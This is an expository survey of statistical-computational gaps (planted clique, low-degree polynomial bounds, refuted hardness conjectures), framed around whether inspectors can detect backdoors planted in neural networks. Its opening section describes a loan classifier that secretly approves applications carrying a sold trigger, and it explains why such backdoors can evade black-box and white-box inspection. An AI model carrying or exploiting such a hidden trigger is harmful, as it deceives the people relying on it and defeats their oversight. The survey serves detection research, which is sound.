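# Statistical-computational gaps and the detection of planted behaviors in neural networks

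## Hidden signals, detection tests and planted behaviors

A statistical-computational gap is a range of conditions under which data contain enough information to reveal a hidden signal, but every known fast algorithm fails to find it. Such gaps occur in problems about random graphs, matrices and high-dimensional data, and they may also arise in the inspection of neural networks. A neural network is a function built from layers of simple arithmetic, and its behavior depends on many numbers called weights. Training sets the weights automatically from examples, and nobody can easily tell from the weights what a network will do. Someone who controls the training can therefore put a behavior into a network that ordinary use does not reveal. Such a *planted behavior* may leave a trace in the weights, but it is unclear whether an inspector could find that trace in a reasonable time.

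*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a loan classifier. The classifier makes a decision based on an applicant's name, age, income, address and requested amount. It is accurate on ordinary applications, but it also approves any application that contains a secret pattern, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount. The company can sell that pattern to customers. A planted behavior that appears only when the input contains a secret pattern is a *backdoor*, and the pattern is its *trigger*. The part of the network that computes the concealed behavior, while the network otherwise acts normally, is a *deceptive circuit*.

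The bank will probably test the classifier on past applications whose outcomes it knows. If one in a billion ordinary applications carries the pattern, a test on 10,000 of them has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of including one that does. Good accuracy is therefore almost no evidence against a backdoor, and the bank has to look for one another way.

### Two distributions and a test

The weights alone don't determine whether a network is clean, because honest training could in principle have produced the same weights by chance. Statisticians therefore ask which of two probability distributions the network came from. The *null distribution*, $Q$, covers networks with nothing planted, and the *planted distribution*, $P$, covers networks that contain the hidden signal. For Goldwasser and colleagues, $Q$ is the distribution of networks produced by an agreed training procedure, and $P$ is the distribution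 produced by the tampering trainer's procedure. Both procedures use random numbers, so each can produce many different networks. The inspector receives one network, without knowing which procedure made it, and applies a *test*, which is a rule that outputs either "planted" or "null".

The secret is also random, because if it were fixed, a trivial algorithm with the answer written into it would always succeed (Wein, 2025, *Computational Complexity of Statistics*). Hardness results in this field therefore concern an inspector who knows how the tampering works in general but not the particular trigger.

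A test can raise a false alarm on an honest network or miss a tampered one. Its *distinguishing advantage* is the probability that it outputs "planted" on a draw from $P$, minus the probability that it does so on a draw from $Q$. A test that catches 60% of tampered networks and raises false alarms on 3% of honest ones has an advantage of 0.57. The advantage is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

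With no limit on running time, the best advantage that any test can reach equals the *total variation distance* between the two distributions. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, define it, for probability densities $p$ and $q$, as

$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q)=\frac{1}{2}\int |p(x)-q(x)|\,dx .$$

The smallest possible sum of a test's false-alarm and miss probabilities is $1-d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q)$, which *Detection of local geometry in random graphs* (2026) derives from the Neyman–Pearson lemma. To see why, let $S$ be the set of networks on which a test outputs "planted". The false-alarm probability is $Q(S)$ and the miss probability is $1-P(S)$, so their sum is $1-(P(S)-Q(S))$, or one minus the advantage. The advantage is largest when $S$ contains exactly the networks that are likelier under $P$ than under $Q$, and it then equals the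 integral above. The distance between one toss of a fair coin and one toss of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time is 0.1. For a hundred tosses of each, it is nearly 0.7.

Most theorems concern a sequence of problems whose size $n$ grows. A test achieves *strong detection* if the sum of its two error probabilities tends to zero as $n$ grows. It achieves *weak detection* if the sum stays below 1 by some fixed margin, so that the test keeps doing better than guessing. Strong detection is possible exactly when the total variation distance tends to 1. *Correlation detection in trees for planted graph alignment* (2021) has a case in which weak detection is possible whenever two random trees share any correlation, but strong detection never is. The application there, matching the vertices of two related graphs, needs only a test whose false alarm probability tends to zero and which catches some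 fixed share of the correlated pairs. Such a test might well be enough for inspecting neural networks too.

### Running time and three grades of hiding

An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input size $n$. For $n = 10{,}000$, an algorithm with $n^2$ steps takes a hundred million steps, and one with $n^3$ takes a trillion. A search with $n^{\log_2 n}$ steps takes about $10^{53}$, and it is not polynomial because the exponent grows with $n$. Polynomial time is a rough stand-in for "fast", since $n^{10}$ is also a polynomial and comes to $10^{40}$ steps at this size. Theorists use it anyway because the definition hardly depends on the type of computer.

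How well a planted behavior is hidden depends on what the inspector can examine and how long they can compute. Goldwasser and colleagues define two levels of hiding, both against polynomial-time tests.

The weaker grade of undetectability concerns *black-box detection*, in which the inspector can only submit inputs and see outputs, as a customer of an online service does. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if every polynomial-time test of this kind has *negligible* advantage, meaning that the advantage eventually falls below every inverse power of $n$ ($1/n$, $1/n^2$ and so on) as $n$ grows.

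In *white-box detection*, the inspector has a complete description of the network, including every weight and connection. White-box undetectability requires that, even with this access, efficient tests have at most a negligible advantage. A slow test might still succeed, because the weights may contain evidence that no efficient test can find.

Bogdanov and colleagues define a stronger grade, statistical undetectability, which sets no limit on a test's computing time. It requires $P$ and $Q$ to be close in total variation distance, so the weights contain almost no evidence to distinguish them. Even an exhaustive search therefore has at most a small advantage.

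Each of the three grades implies the one below it only if "small" means the same thing in all of them. A total variation distance of $1/\sqrt{n}$ tends to zero, which rules out even weak detection, but it is not negligible in the cryptographic sense. A backdoor could therefore meet the statistical definition even if some fast test had a small advantage that tends to zero.

### Planted clique with numbers

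The standard example of a gap comes from random graphs. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with edges joining some pairs of them. A *clique* is a group of vertices in which every pair is joined. Under the null distribution, a fair coin toss determines whether each pair of $n$ vertices is joined. Under the planted distribution, the graph is first generated the same way, and then every pair among $k$ randomly chosen vertices is joined. The inspector sees the graph and has to decide whether it contains a planted clique.

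Cliques also occur by chance, so the first thing to work out is how large the natural ones get. Merrill and Tsilivis, in *Planted Clique as a Case Study for Statistical-Computational Gaps*, start from the expected number of cliques with $k$ vertices in a null graph,

$$\binom{n}{k}\,2^{-\binom{k}{2}},$$

which is the number of ways to choose $k$ vertices times the probability that the coin joined every pair among them. For $n = 10{,}000$ the formula gives about 12 cliques of 21 vertices and about 0.003 cliques of 22. The largest natural clique thus has about 21 vertices. The usual rule, $2\log_2 n$, gives about 27. It is only the leading term for large $n$, and at this size the terms that it drops still matter.

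A simple but very slow test checks every group of 22 vertices and outputs "planted" if any of them is a clique. Since the expected number of natural cliques of that size is 0.003, the probability of a false alarm is at most 0.3%, and the test never misses a planted clique of 22 or more vertices. A clique of 40 vertices is overwhelming evidence of planting, because the expected number of natural cliques of that size is about $10^{-123}$. Conversely, Wein reports a proof that detection is impossible once $k$ falls below $2\log_2 n$ by any fixed percentage. This makes $2\log_2 n$ the *statistical threshold*, the signal strength below which no test works, however long it runs.

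The trouble is the cost. There are about $10^{67}$ groups of 22 vertices among 10,000, and no computer will ever list them.

Fast tests use cruder statistics, and the crudest is the total number of edges. A null graph on 10,000 vertices has 24,997,500 edges on average, with a standard deviation of about 3,535. A clique of 40 vertices contains 780 pairs, about half of which are already edges before planting, so planting it adds about 390 edges. This shifts the edge count by 0.11 standard deviations and gives a test that counts edges an advantage of about 0.04. A clique of 100 gives a shift of 0.7 standard deviations and an advantage of about 0.27, and a clique of 200 gives a shift of 2.8 and an advantage of 0.84. At $k=\sqrt{n}$ the shift stays at 0.7 standard deviations however large the graph is, so edge counting gives weak detection there. Strong detection by edge counting requires $k$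 to grow faster than $\sqrt{n}$.

Better methods exist. Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted $\Theta(\sqrt{n})$-cliques*, review them:

- Picking out the vertices with the most edges works once $k$ is some constant times $\sqrt{n\log n}$.
- The largest eigenvalue of the graph's adjacency matrix (the table of which vertices are joined) gives detection from $\sqrt{n}$, which is 100 vertices here.
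- A message-passing algorithm that Deshpande and Montanari published in 2015 gets down to $0.61\sqrt{n}$, or 61 vertices, in about $n^2$ steps.
- Kunisky and Mao's own method counts small tree-like patterns with the help of fast matrix multiplication. It reaches $0.33\sqrt{n}$, or 33 vertices, in about $n^{2.37}$ steps.

So a clique of 40 among 10,000 vertices is within reach of known polynomial-time methods, even though it is well under the $\sqrt{n}$ usually given in introductions to the subject. The hardness claim is about what happens as the graph grows. Since 40 is about $10{,}000^{0.4}$, a natural extension of the example is to plant a clique of $n^{0.4}$ vertices in larger and larger graphs.

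A trick of Alon, Krivelevich and Sudakov detects smaller cliques but takes more running time. It guesses a few vertices and keeps only the vertices joined to all of them. Each guess removes about half of the remaining graph, but if the guesses all lie in the clique, nearly the whole clique survives. The ratio $k/\sqrt{n}$ therefore rises by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ per correct guess and doubles after two. When $k$ is near $\sqrt{n}$, a random vertex lies in the clique with probability about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so guessing two correctly takes about $n$ attempts. Each halving of the smallest detectable ratio thus multiplies the running time by about $n$. The running time stays polynomial for a fixed ratio. For a clique of $n^{0.4}$ vertices, however, the ratio is $n^{-0.1}$, which shrinks as $n$ grows, so the exponent in the running time increases without limit.

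The table extends the example to larger values, using the exponents Kunisky and Mao give for each ratio. These exponents describe growth and leave out constant factors, so the step counts are only rough estimates.

| Vertices $n$ | $2\log_2 n$ | Planted clique $n^{0.4}$ | $\sqrt{n}$ | Clique size divided by $\sqrt{n}$ | Running time | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^4$ | 27 | 40 | 100 | 0.40 | $n^{2.37}$ | $3\times10^{9}$ |
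| $10^6$ | 40 | 251 | 1,000 | 0.25 | $n^{2.79}$ | $6\times10^{16}$ |
| $10^{10}$ | 66 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.10 | $n^{4.20}$ | $10^{42}$ |

In the last row the planted clique is 150 times larger than anything that chance would produce, and the best known method is hopeless.

The planted clique conjecture, in the form that Kunisky and Mao use, states that no polynomial-time algorithm achieves strong detection when $k \le n^{1/2-\varepsilon}$, for any fixed $\varepsilon>0$. The *computational threshold*, the signal strength below which no polynomial-time test is known or believed to work, is therefore of order $\sqrt{n}$. Nobody has proved the conjecture, and an outright proof would settle whether P equals NP. Wein explains that current tools can't prove it even if we assume that P and NP differ, because the classical theory of NP-hardness concerns the worst possible input, while planted clique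 concerns typical random ones. Decades of failed attempts to find such an algorithm support the conjecture, as do proofs that whole families of algorithms fail. Many of those proofs bound the *low-degree advantage*, the largest separation that any polynomial of bounded degree achieves between null and planted.

### Impossible, hard and easy

The two thresholds cut the range of clique sizes into three regions:

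```
 impossible  |             hard              |       easy
-------------+-------------------------------+------------------> k
         2 log2(n)                        sqrt(n)
```

No test works in the left region, and polynomial-time tests work in the right region. The region between them is the statistical-computational gap, where exhaustive search succeeds but no polynomial-time test is known. A theorem establishes the left border. At the right border, theorems cover only the easy side, where a working algorithm proves that the problem is easy. The claim that the problem is hard inside the gap depends on the conjecture.

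Problems described as "hard" also vary widely in difficulty. Planted clique is a mild case, because exhaustive search takes $n^{O(\log n)}$ steps, far fewer than an exponential number, and because the running time rises gradually as the clique shrinks below $\sqrt{n}$. Wein contrasts this with community detection, which means finding hidden groups in a random graph whose members link to one another at a different rate than to outsiders. There the best known running time jumps at a sharp threshold from polynomial to almost fully exponential. This second kind of hardness is much more useful for hiding a signal.

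Some problems have not been fully mapped. *Detection of local geometry in random graphs* includes a fourth region where low-degree polynomials provably fail and nobody knows whether slower tests would succeed.

### Detecting a signal and recovering it

Detection means deciding whether a signal is present, while *recovery* means finding the signal itself, such as the vertices that form the clique or the trigger in a neural network. An algorithm that recovers the clique can also be used to detect it. The inspector runs the algorithm, checks whether the returned vertices form a clique of the right size, and outputs "planted" if they do. This works only if the inspector can check the answer and such structures practically never occur under the null distribution.

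For planted clique, a known reduction turns detection algorithms into recovery algorithms, but Wein describes this as special to that problem. If the planted structure is a denser subgraph instead of a full clique, counting edges may detect it even when the signal is much too weak for any known fast method to locate it.

*Information-Theoretic Thresholds for Planted Dense Cycles* (2024) studies graphs that hide a ring of vertices with extra edges between near neighbors. The edge density is $n^{-a}$, and the ring's width is a fraction $n^{-b}$ of the graph. With unlimited time, detection and recovery become possible at the same point, but low-degree polynomials can detect the ring in some cases where they cannot recover it. At $b = 0.3$, both tasks are possible in principle when $a$ is below 0.7, but low-degree detection needs $a$ below 0.6 and low-degree recovery needs $a$ below 0.4. At $a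 = 0.5$, a fast test can therefore establish that the ring exists, while finding it appears to be infeasible. Similarly, an inspector who fails to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger may still be able to tell that the network contains a backdoor.

The word "clean" might suggest a more demanding task, called *refutation*, which is to prove that nothing is there. A refutation algorithm must never clear a graph that contains a clique of the size in question, and it must clear almost every null graph. One such algorithm uses a matrix with $+1$ for each edge and $-1$ for each missing edge. Any graph with a clique of $k$ vertices gives this matrix an eigenvalue of at least $k-1$. In a null graph on 10,000 vertices the largest eigenvalue is about 200, so computing it proves that the graph has no clique of more than about 201 vertices. The largest clique in such a graph actually has about 21 vertices.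 Refutation is at least as hard as detection, because any refutation algorithm can be used as a detection test, and for some problems it is strictly harder. An inspector may therefore have a good detector for tampered networks and still be unable to certify that a particular network is free of tampering.

### What a diagram for networks would need

Drawing the same three regions for neural networks requires a null distribution, a measure of signal strength and a size that grows. Random graphs come with all three, because the coin tosses define the null distribution, $k$ measures the signal strength and $n$ is the size.

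For some simple networks, the null distribution can be written down explicitly. If honest training leaves a layer of weights that are independent Gaussian random numbers, the inspector has to detect a hidden direction in Gaussian data. Two well-studied problems have this form. In *sparse PCA detection*, the data have extra variance along an unknown direction with few nonzero entries, and in *continuous learning with errors* (CLWE), they are nearly periodic along an unknown direction. When all of a network's weights have been trained for a long time, nobody can write down the null distribution, and it is unclear which honest networks to compare it with.

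Signal strength is harder to define for planted behaviors than for planted clique, where a single number determines how visible the signal is. A planted behavior could be faint because it changes few weights, because it changes many weights slightly, or because its trigger is rare, and it can be faint in one of these ways without being faint in the others. A measure of signal strength is useful for a phase diagram only if detection gets steadily easier as the measure increases.

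Wein notes that gaps appear when the number of unknowns grows along with the amount of data, and every statement about polynomial time refers to that growth. Goldwasser and colleagues include this growth in their definitions through a parameter $n$ that can stand for the dimension of the learning problem. An actual inspector, however, has one network of one size. The clique of 40 belongs to a sequence that is infeasible under the conjecture, yet at 10,000 vertices a known algorithm handles it in a few billion steps. No asymptotic theorem can determine whether a given real network is closer to the first row of that table or to the last.

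## Low-degree polynomials as evidence that a signal is hard to find

Since nobody can prove that every fast test for a planted clique fails, theorists prove that particular families of tests fail. The family they use most often is low-degree polynomials in the data. For a graph, the data are variables $Y_{ij}$, one for each pair of vertices, equal to $+1$ if an edge joins the pair and $-1$ if not. Counting edges means adding up these variables, which is a polynomial of degree 1. Counting triangles requires products of three variables, so that polynomial has degree 3. To use a polynomial as a test, an inspector computes its value and outputs "planted" if the value passes a cutoff.

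### The best polynomial of a given degree

A polynomial $f$ helps to tell $P$ from $Q$ if its averages under the two distributions lie far apart compared with its ordinary fluctuations. The low-degree advantage measures this for the best polynomial of degree at most $D$:

$$\mathrm{Adv}_{\le D}=\max_{\deg f\le D}\frac{\mathbb{E}_P f-\mathbb{E}_Q f}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_Q f}} .$$

For a clique of 40 among 10,000 vertices, the best polynomial of degree 1 is the edge count, and its advantage is the shift of 0.11 standard deviations calculated earlier. This kind of advantage can exceed 1, unlike the distinguishing advantage.

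The maximum looks hard to compute, but it has a simple form. Kunisky, Wein and Bandeira (2019), in *Notes on Computational Hardness of Hypothesis Testing*, start from the likelihood ratio $L=p/q$, which tells how much likelier the data are under $P$ than under $Q$. Averaging $f$ under $P$ is the same as averaging $Lf$ under $Q$, so

$$\mathbb{E}_P f-\mathbb{E}_Q f=\mathbb{E}_Q[(L-1)f].$$

Adding a constant to $f$ changes neither the gap nor the variance, so we can assume $f$ has mean zero under $Q$. Its standard deviation is then its length $\|f\|=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_Q f^2}$. The gap is at most $\|L-1\|\cdot\|f\|$ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, with equality when $f$ is a multiple of $L-1$. Without a limit on the degree, the advantage would therefore be $\|L-1\|$.

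With a limit on the degree, we split $L-1$ into two parts. One part, $L^{\le D}-1$, is its projection onto the polynomials of degree at most $D$. The remainder is perpendicular to all of those polynomials, so it adds nothing to $\mathbb{E}_Q[(L-1)f]$. The same inequality applied to the projection gives

$$\mathrm{Adv}_{\le D}=\|L^{\le D}-1\| .$$

To compute the length of a projection, we add up its squared coordinates. Take polynomials $h_0=1,h_1,h_2,\dots$ that span everything up to degree $D$ and that are orthonormal, which means that under $Q$ each has length 1 and any two are perpendicular. The coordinate of $L$ along $h_i$ is $\mathbb{E}_Q[Lh_i]=\mathbb{E}_P h_i$, and so

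$$\mathrm{Adv}_{\le D}^2=\sum_{i\ge 1}\left(\mathbb{E}_P h_i\right)^2 .$$

Without the degree limit, a small value would prove that no test can distinguish the two distributions well. The total variation distance is half the average of $|L-1|$ under $Q$, which is at most $\|L-1\|/2$, so a length of 0.1 would limit every test to a distinguishing advantage of at most 0.05. This guarantee no longer holds once we cut off the high degrees.

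### Where the square root of n comes from

For planted clique, the calculation takes a few lines. It is easiest in a version where each vertex joins the clique independently with probability $k/n$, so the average clique size is $k$.

Choose any set of pairs, which we can draw as a small pattern such as a triangle or a path, and multiply the variables $Y_{ij}$ of those pairs. Under the null distribution these products are orthonormal, because each variable is a fair toss between $+1$ and $-1$. Under the planted distribution, suppose that the pattern touches $v$ vertices. If all of them lie in the clique, every variable is $+1$ and so is the product. If any of them lies outside, at least one variable is still a fair toss and the product averages to zero. The average is therefore the probability that all $v$ vertices lie in the clique, $(k/n)^v$, and

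$$\mathrm{Adv}_{\le D}^2=\sum_{\text{patterns with at most }D\text{ pairs}}\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^{2v}.$$

A shape with $v$ vertices fits into the graph in about $n^v$ places, up to a constant factor, so its copies together contribute about $n^v(k/n)^{2v}=(k^2/n)^v$. This contribution switches from shrinking to growing with $n$ at $k^2=n$. With $k=n^{0.4}$, triangles contribute about $n^{-0.6}$, and larger shapes contribute less. With $k=n^{0.6}$, single edges alone contribute about $n^{0.4}$, which grows without limit.

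Even the constant in front of $\sqrt n$ has some meaning. There are $v^{v-2}$ trees on $v$ labeled vertices, and with the factor $1/v!$ for choosing the vertices, the trees contribute roughly $(ek^2/n)^v$. These terms shrink as $v$ grows exactly when $k < \sqrt{n/e} \approx 0.61\sqrt n$. Deshpande and Montanari's message-passing algorithm stops working at the same threshold.

The number of shapes grows too, and this is why the degree needs a limit. For $n=10{,}000$ and $k=40$, adding up all patterns on exactly $v$ vertices gives these contributions to the squared advantage:

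| Vertices in the pattern | Most pairs it can have | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.013 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.0027 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.0011 |
| 6 | 15 | 0.0006 |
| 8 | 28 | 0.0027 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.10 |
| 11 | 55 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 66 | 43 |

As $v$ increases, the contributions first fall and then grow rapidly, because the number of graphs on $v$ vertices grows like $2^{v^2/2}$. The large terms at high $v$ reflect the evidence that exhaustive search uses. A search for cliques of about $\log n$ vertices looks at about $(\log n)^2$ pairs at once, so it needs a polynomial of about that degree. Wein gives the matching theorem. For $k=n^a$ with $a<1/2$, polynomials whose degree grows more slowly than $(\log n/\log\log n)^2$ cannot separate the two distributions even weakly. When $a>1/2$, a polynomial of degree 1 is enough.

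### Why the logarithm stands in for polynomial time

A polynomial of fixed degree $D$ in $n^2$ variables has at most about $n^{2D}$ terms, so a computer can evaluate it in polynomial time term by term. Theorists would like to reason in the other direction and conclude that if all polynomials of degree about $\log n$ fail, then all polynomial-time algorithms fail.

The main reason for choosing $\log n$ is that many good algorithms compute the largest eigenvalue of some matrix $M$. Suppose that under the null distribution all $n$ eigenvalues lie between $-1$ and $1$, and that planting pushes one of them up to $1+\varepsilon$. The sum of the eigenvalues' $2m$-th powers equals the trace of $M^{2m}$, which is a polynomial of degree $2m$ in the entries of $M$. It is at most $n$ under the null distribution and at least $(1+\varepsilon)^{2m}$ under the planted one. The two are certain to differ once

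$$m>\frac{\log n}{2\log(1+\varepsilon)} .$$

For $n=10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this gives $m=49$, or degree 98. For fixed $\varepsilon$, the degree grows only logarithmically with $n$.

Subgraph counts are polynomials, and in the cases that theorists have analyzed, a fixed number of message-passing rounds can be approximated by a polynomial of fixed degree. Some fast computations need a high degree. For example, the determinant of an $n\times n$ matrix has degree $n$ but can be computed in about $n^3$ steps. Theorists hope that high-degree polynomials that are fast to compute don't help with the usual statistical problems. On that assumption, Bandeira, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *Spectral Planting and the Hardness of Refuting Cuts, Colorability, and Communities*, take the failure of polynomials of degree well above $\log n$ as evidence that no polynomial-time test exists. A finer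 version of the rule equates degree $D$ with a running time of about $n^D$, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

### What a bounded advantage rules out

If the advantage stays bounded as $n$ grows, no polynomial of that degree can have a gap between its two averages that is much larger than its fluctuations under both distributions. If the advantage tends to zero, the gap must become negligible compared with the fluctuations. This is weaker than showing that every test that compares a polynomial with a cutoff fails. Hsieh, Kane and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Implications of the Low-Degree Heuristic*, point out that even an advantage of exactly zero only makes the averages agree, and two quantities with the same average can have different histograms. Wein lists the failure of cutoff tests as an important open question. *Analysis of Polynomial Threshold Functions on Random Regular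 Graphs* (2026) studies these tests for one detection problem on random graphs.

A large low-degree advantage can also be misleading. Suppose one planted graph in a hundred has every pair of vertices joined and the other ninety-nine are ordinary null graphs. With 10,000 vertices, the average edge count rises by 70 standard deviations, yet no test has a distinguishing advantage above 0.01. Rare planted samples also inflate the low-degree advantage, though less severely, in several real problems where detection is hard. Theorists then remove the rare samples and compute the low-degree advantage for the rest.

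The low-degree method is closely related to two other frameworks, statistical queries and the sum-of-squares hierarchy. A statistical-query algorithm can't see individual samples and can only request the average of a function over them, which it receives with some error. Brennan and colleagues proved in 2021 that, under mild conditions, the standard lower bounds for such algorithms and bounds on the low-degree advantage imply each other. *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Random Classification Noise* (2023) uses this result to turn a query bound into a low-degree bound for learning a linear classifier from examples with randomly flipped labels. The sum-of-squares hierarchy is a sequence of increasingly large convex optimization problems that can certify that no clique of a given size exists. The low-degree method grew out of proofs that this hierarchy fails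 on planted clique, but no general theorem links the two yet. Because refutation can be harder than detection, a sum-of-squares failure doesn't always mean that detection is hard. Wein considers low-degree polynomials a more reliable predictor of hardness than statistical queries, which give the wrong prediction for tensor PCA (finding a hidden direction in a noisy three-way array).

### The record

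The best argument for the method is its record. Wein's survey lists about forty models in which the degree a polynomial needs agrees with the running time of the best known algorithm. They include planted cliques and dense subgraphs, community detection, hidden directions in random matrices and tensors, sparse regression, group testing and mixtures of Gaussians. In community detection, the method predicts exactly where the sharp threshold lies. In tensor PCA, it also matches the gradual rise in running time as the signal gets weaker.

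A prediction counts as correct in this record if it agrees with the best known algorithm, so a better algorithm could still show it to be wrong. Some positive results are also missing. Nobody has written down a proof that polynomials of degree about $\log n$ succeed for cliques of size $\epsilon\sqrt n$, for a small constant $\epsilon$, where known algorithms work. Wein also knows of no proof that polynomials of higher degree succeed where algorithms that take more than polynomial time do. Such proofs would rule out the worry that low-degree polynomials are simply weak everywhere. Still, forty agreements across such different problems are unlikely to be a coincidence.

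Schramm and Wein (2020), in *Computational Barriers to Estimation from Low-Degree Polynomials*, note that nothing obvious makes the failure of low-degree tests matter for more powerful algorithms. In a doctoral thesis of 2018, Samuel Hopkins turned the pattern into a precise conjecture. For graphs it has three conditions:

- Under the null distribution, every pair of vertices is joined or not by an independent fair coin toss.
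- The planted distribution is symmetric, so that relabeling the vertices doesn't change it.
- The inspector sees a noisy planted graph, in which a fresh coin toss has replaced each entry with some fixed probability $\varepsilon$.

According to the conjecture, if the advantage of the noiseless planted distribution stays bounded up to degree $(\log n)^{1+c}$ for some $c>0$, then no polynomial-time test achieves strong detection on the noisy version. The exponent is slightly above 1 to leave a margin over the degree that eigenvalue methods need.

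### Brittle tests and the need for noise

The noise condition exists because of a problem called XOR-SAT. There are $n$ unknown bits and $m$ equations, each giving the sum of three of the bits modulo 2. The right-hand sides are random in the null case and all agree with one hidden assignment in the planted case. Once $m$ is well above $n$, Gaussian elimination (the standard method for solving linear equations) distinguishes the two cases, because equations with random right-hand sides almost never have a common solution. Low-degree polynomials fail until $m$ reaches about $n^{3/2}$. With 10,000 unknowns, elimination needs somewhat more than 10,000 equations, while low-degree polynomials need on the order of a million.

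The reason is that a set of right-hand sides carries information only if the left-hand sides cancel, with every unknown appearing an even number of times. When equations are scarce, the smallest sets that cancel are very large, and a polynomial needs a degree as high as the number of equations in a set to use it. Elimination finds such sets easily, but it works only if every equation in them is exact. If noise flips each right-hand side with probability 1%, the sum over a set of 1,000 equations has a bias of only $0.98^{1000}$, about two parts in a billion. Wein reports that theorists believe the noisy problem to be truly hard below $n^{3/2}$ equations.

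Lattice reduction is a second brittle method. A lattice consists of all whole-number combinations of some given vectors, and the Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász algorithm looks for short vectors in it. The algorithm can find a hidden vector of $+1$s and $-1$s in a random $d$-dimensional subspace of $n$-dimensional space for every $d$ up to $n-1$, whereas low-degree methods need $d$ well below $\sqrt n$. It also fails when a small amount of noise is added.

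Planted clique also fails the noise condition. Replacing some entries at random removes edges from inside the clique, so Hopkins's conjecture covers only a version in which the planted subgraph is very dense rather than complete.

### Codes and the need for symmetry

Error-correcting codes provide a fast test that does survive noise. A code is a set of bit strings, called codewords, that differ from one another in enough places that a decoder can recover a codeword after some of its bits have been changed. Holmgren and Wein (2020), in *Counterexamples to the Low-Degree Conjecture*, let the planted data be a random codeword and the null data a random string. For suitable codes, any set of bits up to a fixed fraction of the length is uniformly random, so the advantage is exactly zero up to a degree proportional to $n$. Yet a decoder can easily distinguish the two, even with noise, because a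 noisy codeword is still close to a codeword and a random string is not. This doesn't contradict Hopkins's conjecture for bits, because that conjecture assumes a symmetric distribution and this one depends on the order of the bits, which the decoder needs to know.

Holmgren and Wein refuted the original conjecture for data made of real numbers. A single real number can encode many bits, including a label that gives its position in the codeword, so the codeword can be recovered even after the numbers are shuffled. Hopkins's noise replaces a few of the numbers and leaves the rest exactly unchanged. Holmgren and Wein proposed to repair the conjecture by perturbing every number slightly. For Gaussian data, a noisy entry would be $\sqrt{1-\delta}\,x+\sqrt{\delta}\,y$, where $x$ is the planted value and $y$ is a fresh Gaussian.

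### Two refutations

Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) refuted the repaired conjecture in *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False*. They built a planted distribution that meets all three conditions and for which polynomials have zero advantage up to degree $n^{1-O(\varepsilon)}$. Their test detects the signal in $n^{O(\log n)}$ steps, although the usual rule predicts that detection takes nearly exponential time.

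The hidden signal is a polynomial over a finite field with about $n$ elements. Each of $n/2$ columns of the adjacency matrix contains, in binary, a random input to that polynomial and the corresponding output, which takes about $2\log_2 n$ rows. All other entries are random, and a random relabeling of the vertices hides which rows matter. Any small set of entries looks perfectly random because it reveals too few of the polynomial's values to constrain the others. The test tries every ordered choice of rows and, for each, runs a decoder that recovers the polynomial even if noise has spoiled most of the columns. For $n=10{,}000$ there are about 28 such rows and about $10^{112}$ choices, so the test is impractical. Its existence refuted the general rule linking degree to running time, but not the version for polynomial time.

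In *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, Mao (2026) also refuted the polynomial-time version of the conjecture, working out the final construction and its proof with ChatGPT's help. For any fixed $r\ge3$, there is a symmetric planted distribution on graphs for which polynomials have zero advantage up to degree proportional to $(\log n)^{r-1}$. Yet if the noise rate is below some fixed positive level, a test achieves strong detection in $O(n^2)$ steps, no more than it takes to read the graph.

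In Mao's planted graphs, every vertex $i$ has a hidden bit string $v_i$, and a random function $B(v_i,v_j)$, linear in each string, determines whether an edge joins $i$ and $j$. Any small collection of strings is linearly independent, so any small collection of edges looks like fair coin tosses. But each string contains the values of many fixed polynomials at a single point, and that point has only about $\log n$ bits.

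To exploit this, the test picks a number of anchor vertices proportional to $\log n$ and about $\sqrt n$ other vertices. For each of the other vertices, it records which anchors that vertex is joined to in a column of bits. It extends each column with products of its entries and computes the rank of the resulting matrix modulo 2. In a random graph, the extended columns are almost surely linearly independent. In a planted graph, the columns unaffected by noise outnumber the dimensions of the space they lie in, so they are linearly dependent. The test again uses Gaussian elimination, but on short columns. Each column has only about $\log n$ original entries, so at a low noise rate many columns are unaffected, and the affected ones can't remove a dependence among the rest.

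The planted distribution is strange. Mao's proof shows that suitable points exist but gives no polynomial-time way to find them, so a sampler needs some precomputed information, although the test does not. The conjecture also fails for Gaussian data, since the counterexample carries over with slight noise on every entry.

Hsieh and colleagues proved a positive result for a much stronger kind of symmetry. Suppose that the data are $n$ bits and that the planted distribution stays the same under every reordering of them. If the squared advantage is at most $\delta$ up to a degree of some constant times $(\log n)/\varepsilon$, then after noise at rate $\varepsilon$ the total variation distance from the null distribution is at most of order

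$$\frac{\delta}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{1}{\sqrt n\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

A vanishing low-degree advantage then rules out all tests, including slow ones. Under full symmetry, only the number of ones matters, so the proof reduces to a one-dimensional problem. In a graph, relabeling the vertices moves the entries only in a coordinated way, so much more structure can survive. For matrices with Gaussian entries, Hsieh and colleagues could show only that counts of fixed-size patterns fail. To cover eigenvalue methods, the result would have to extend to patterns of about $\log n$ vertices.

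### What such a bound is worth

Nobody has found a natural condition that would repair the conjecture. Mao suggests excluding algebraic structure that a fast test can still detect after noise, but this comes close to assuming the conclusion. Buhai and colleagues still accept a vanishing advantage as some evidence of hardness, but advise considerable caution with new and little-studied problems, such as those in cryptography. Wein, whose survey takes their refutation into account, still ranks low-degree polynomials among the most reliable ways to predict where a problem becomes hard.

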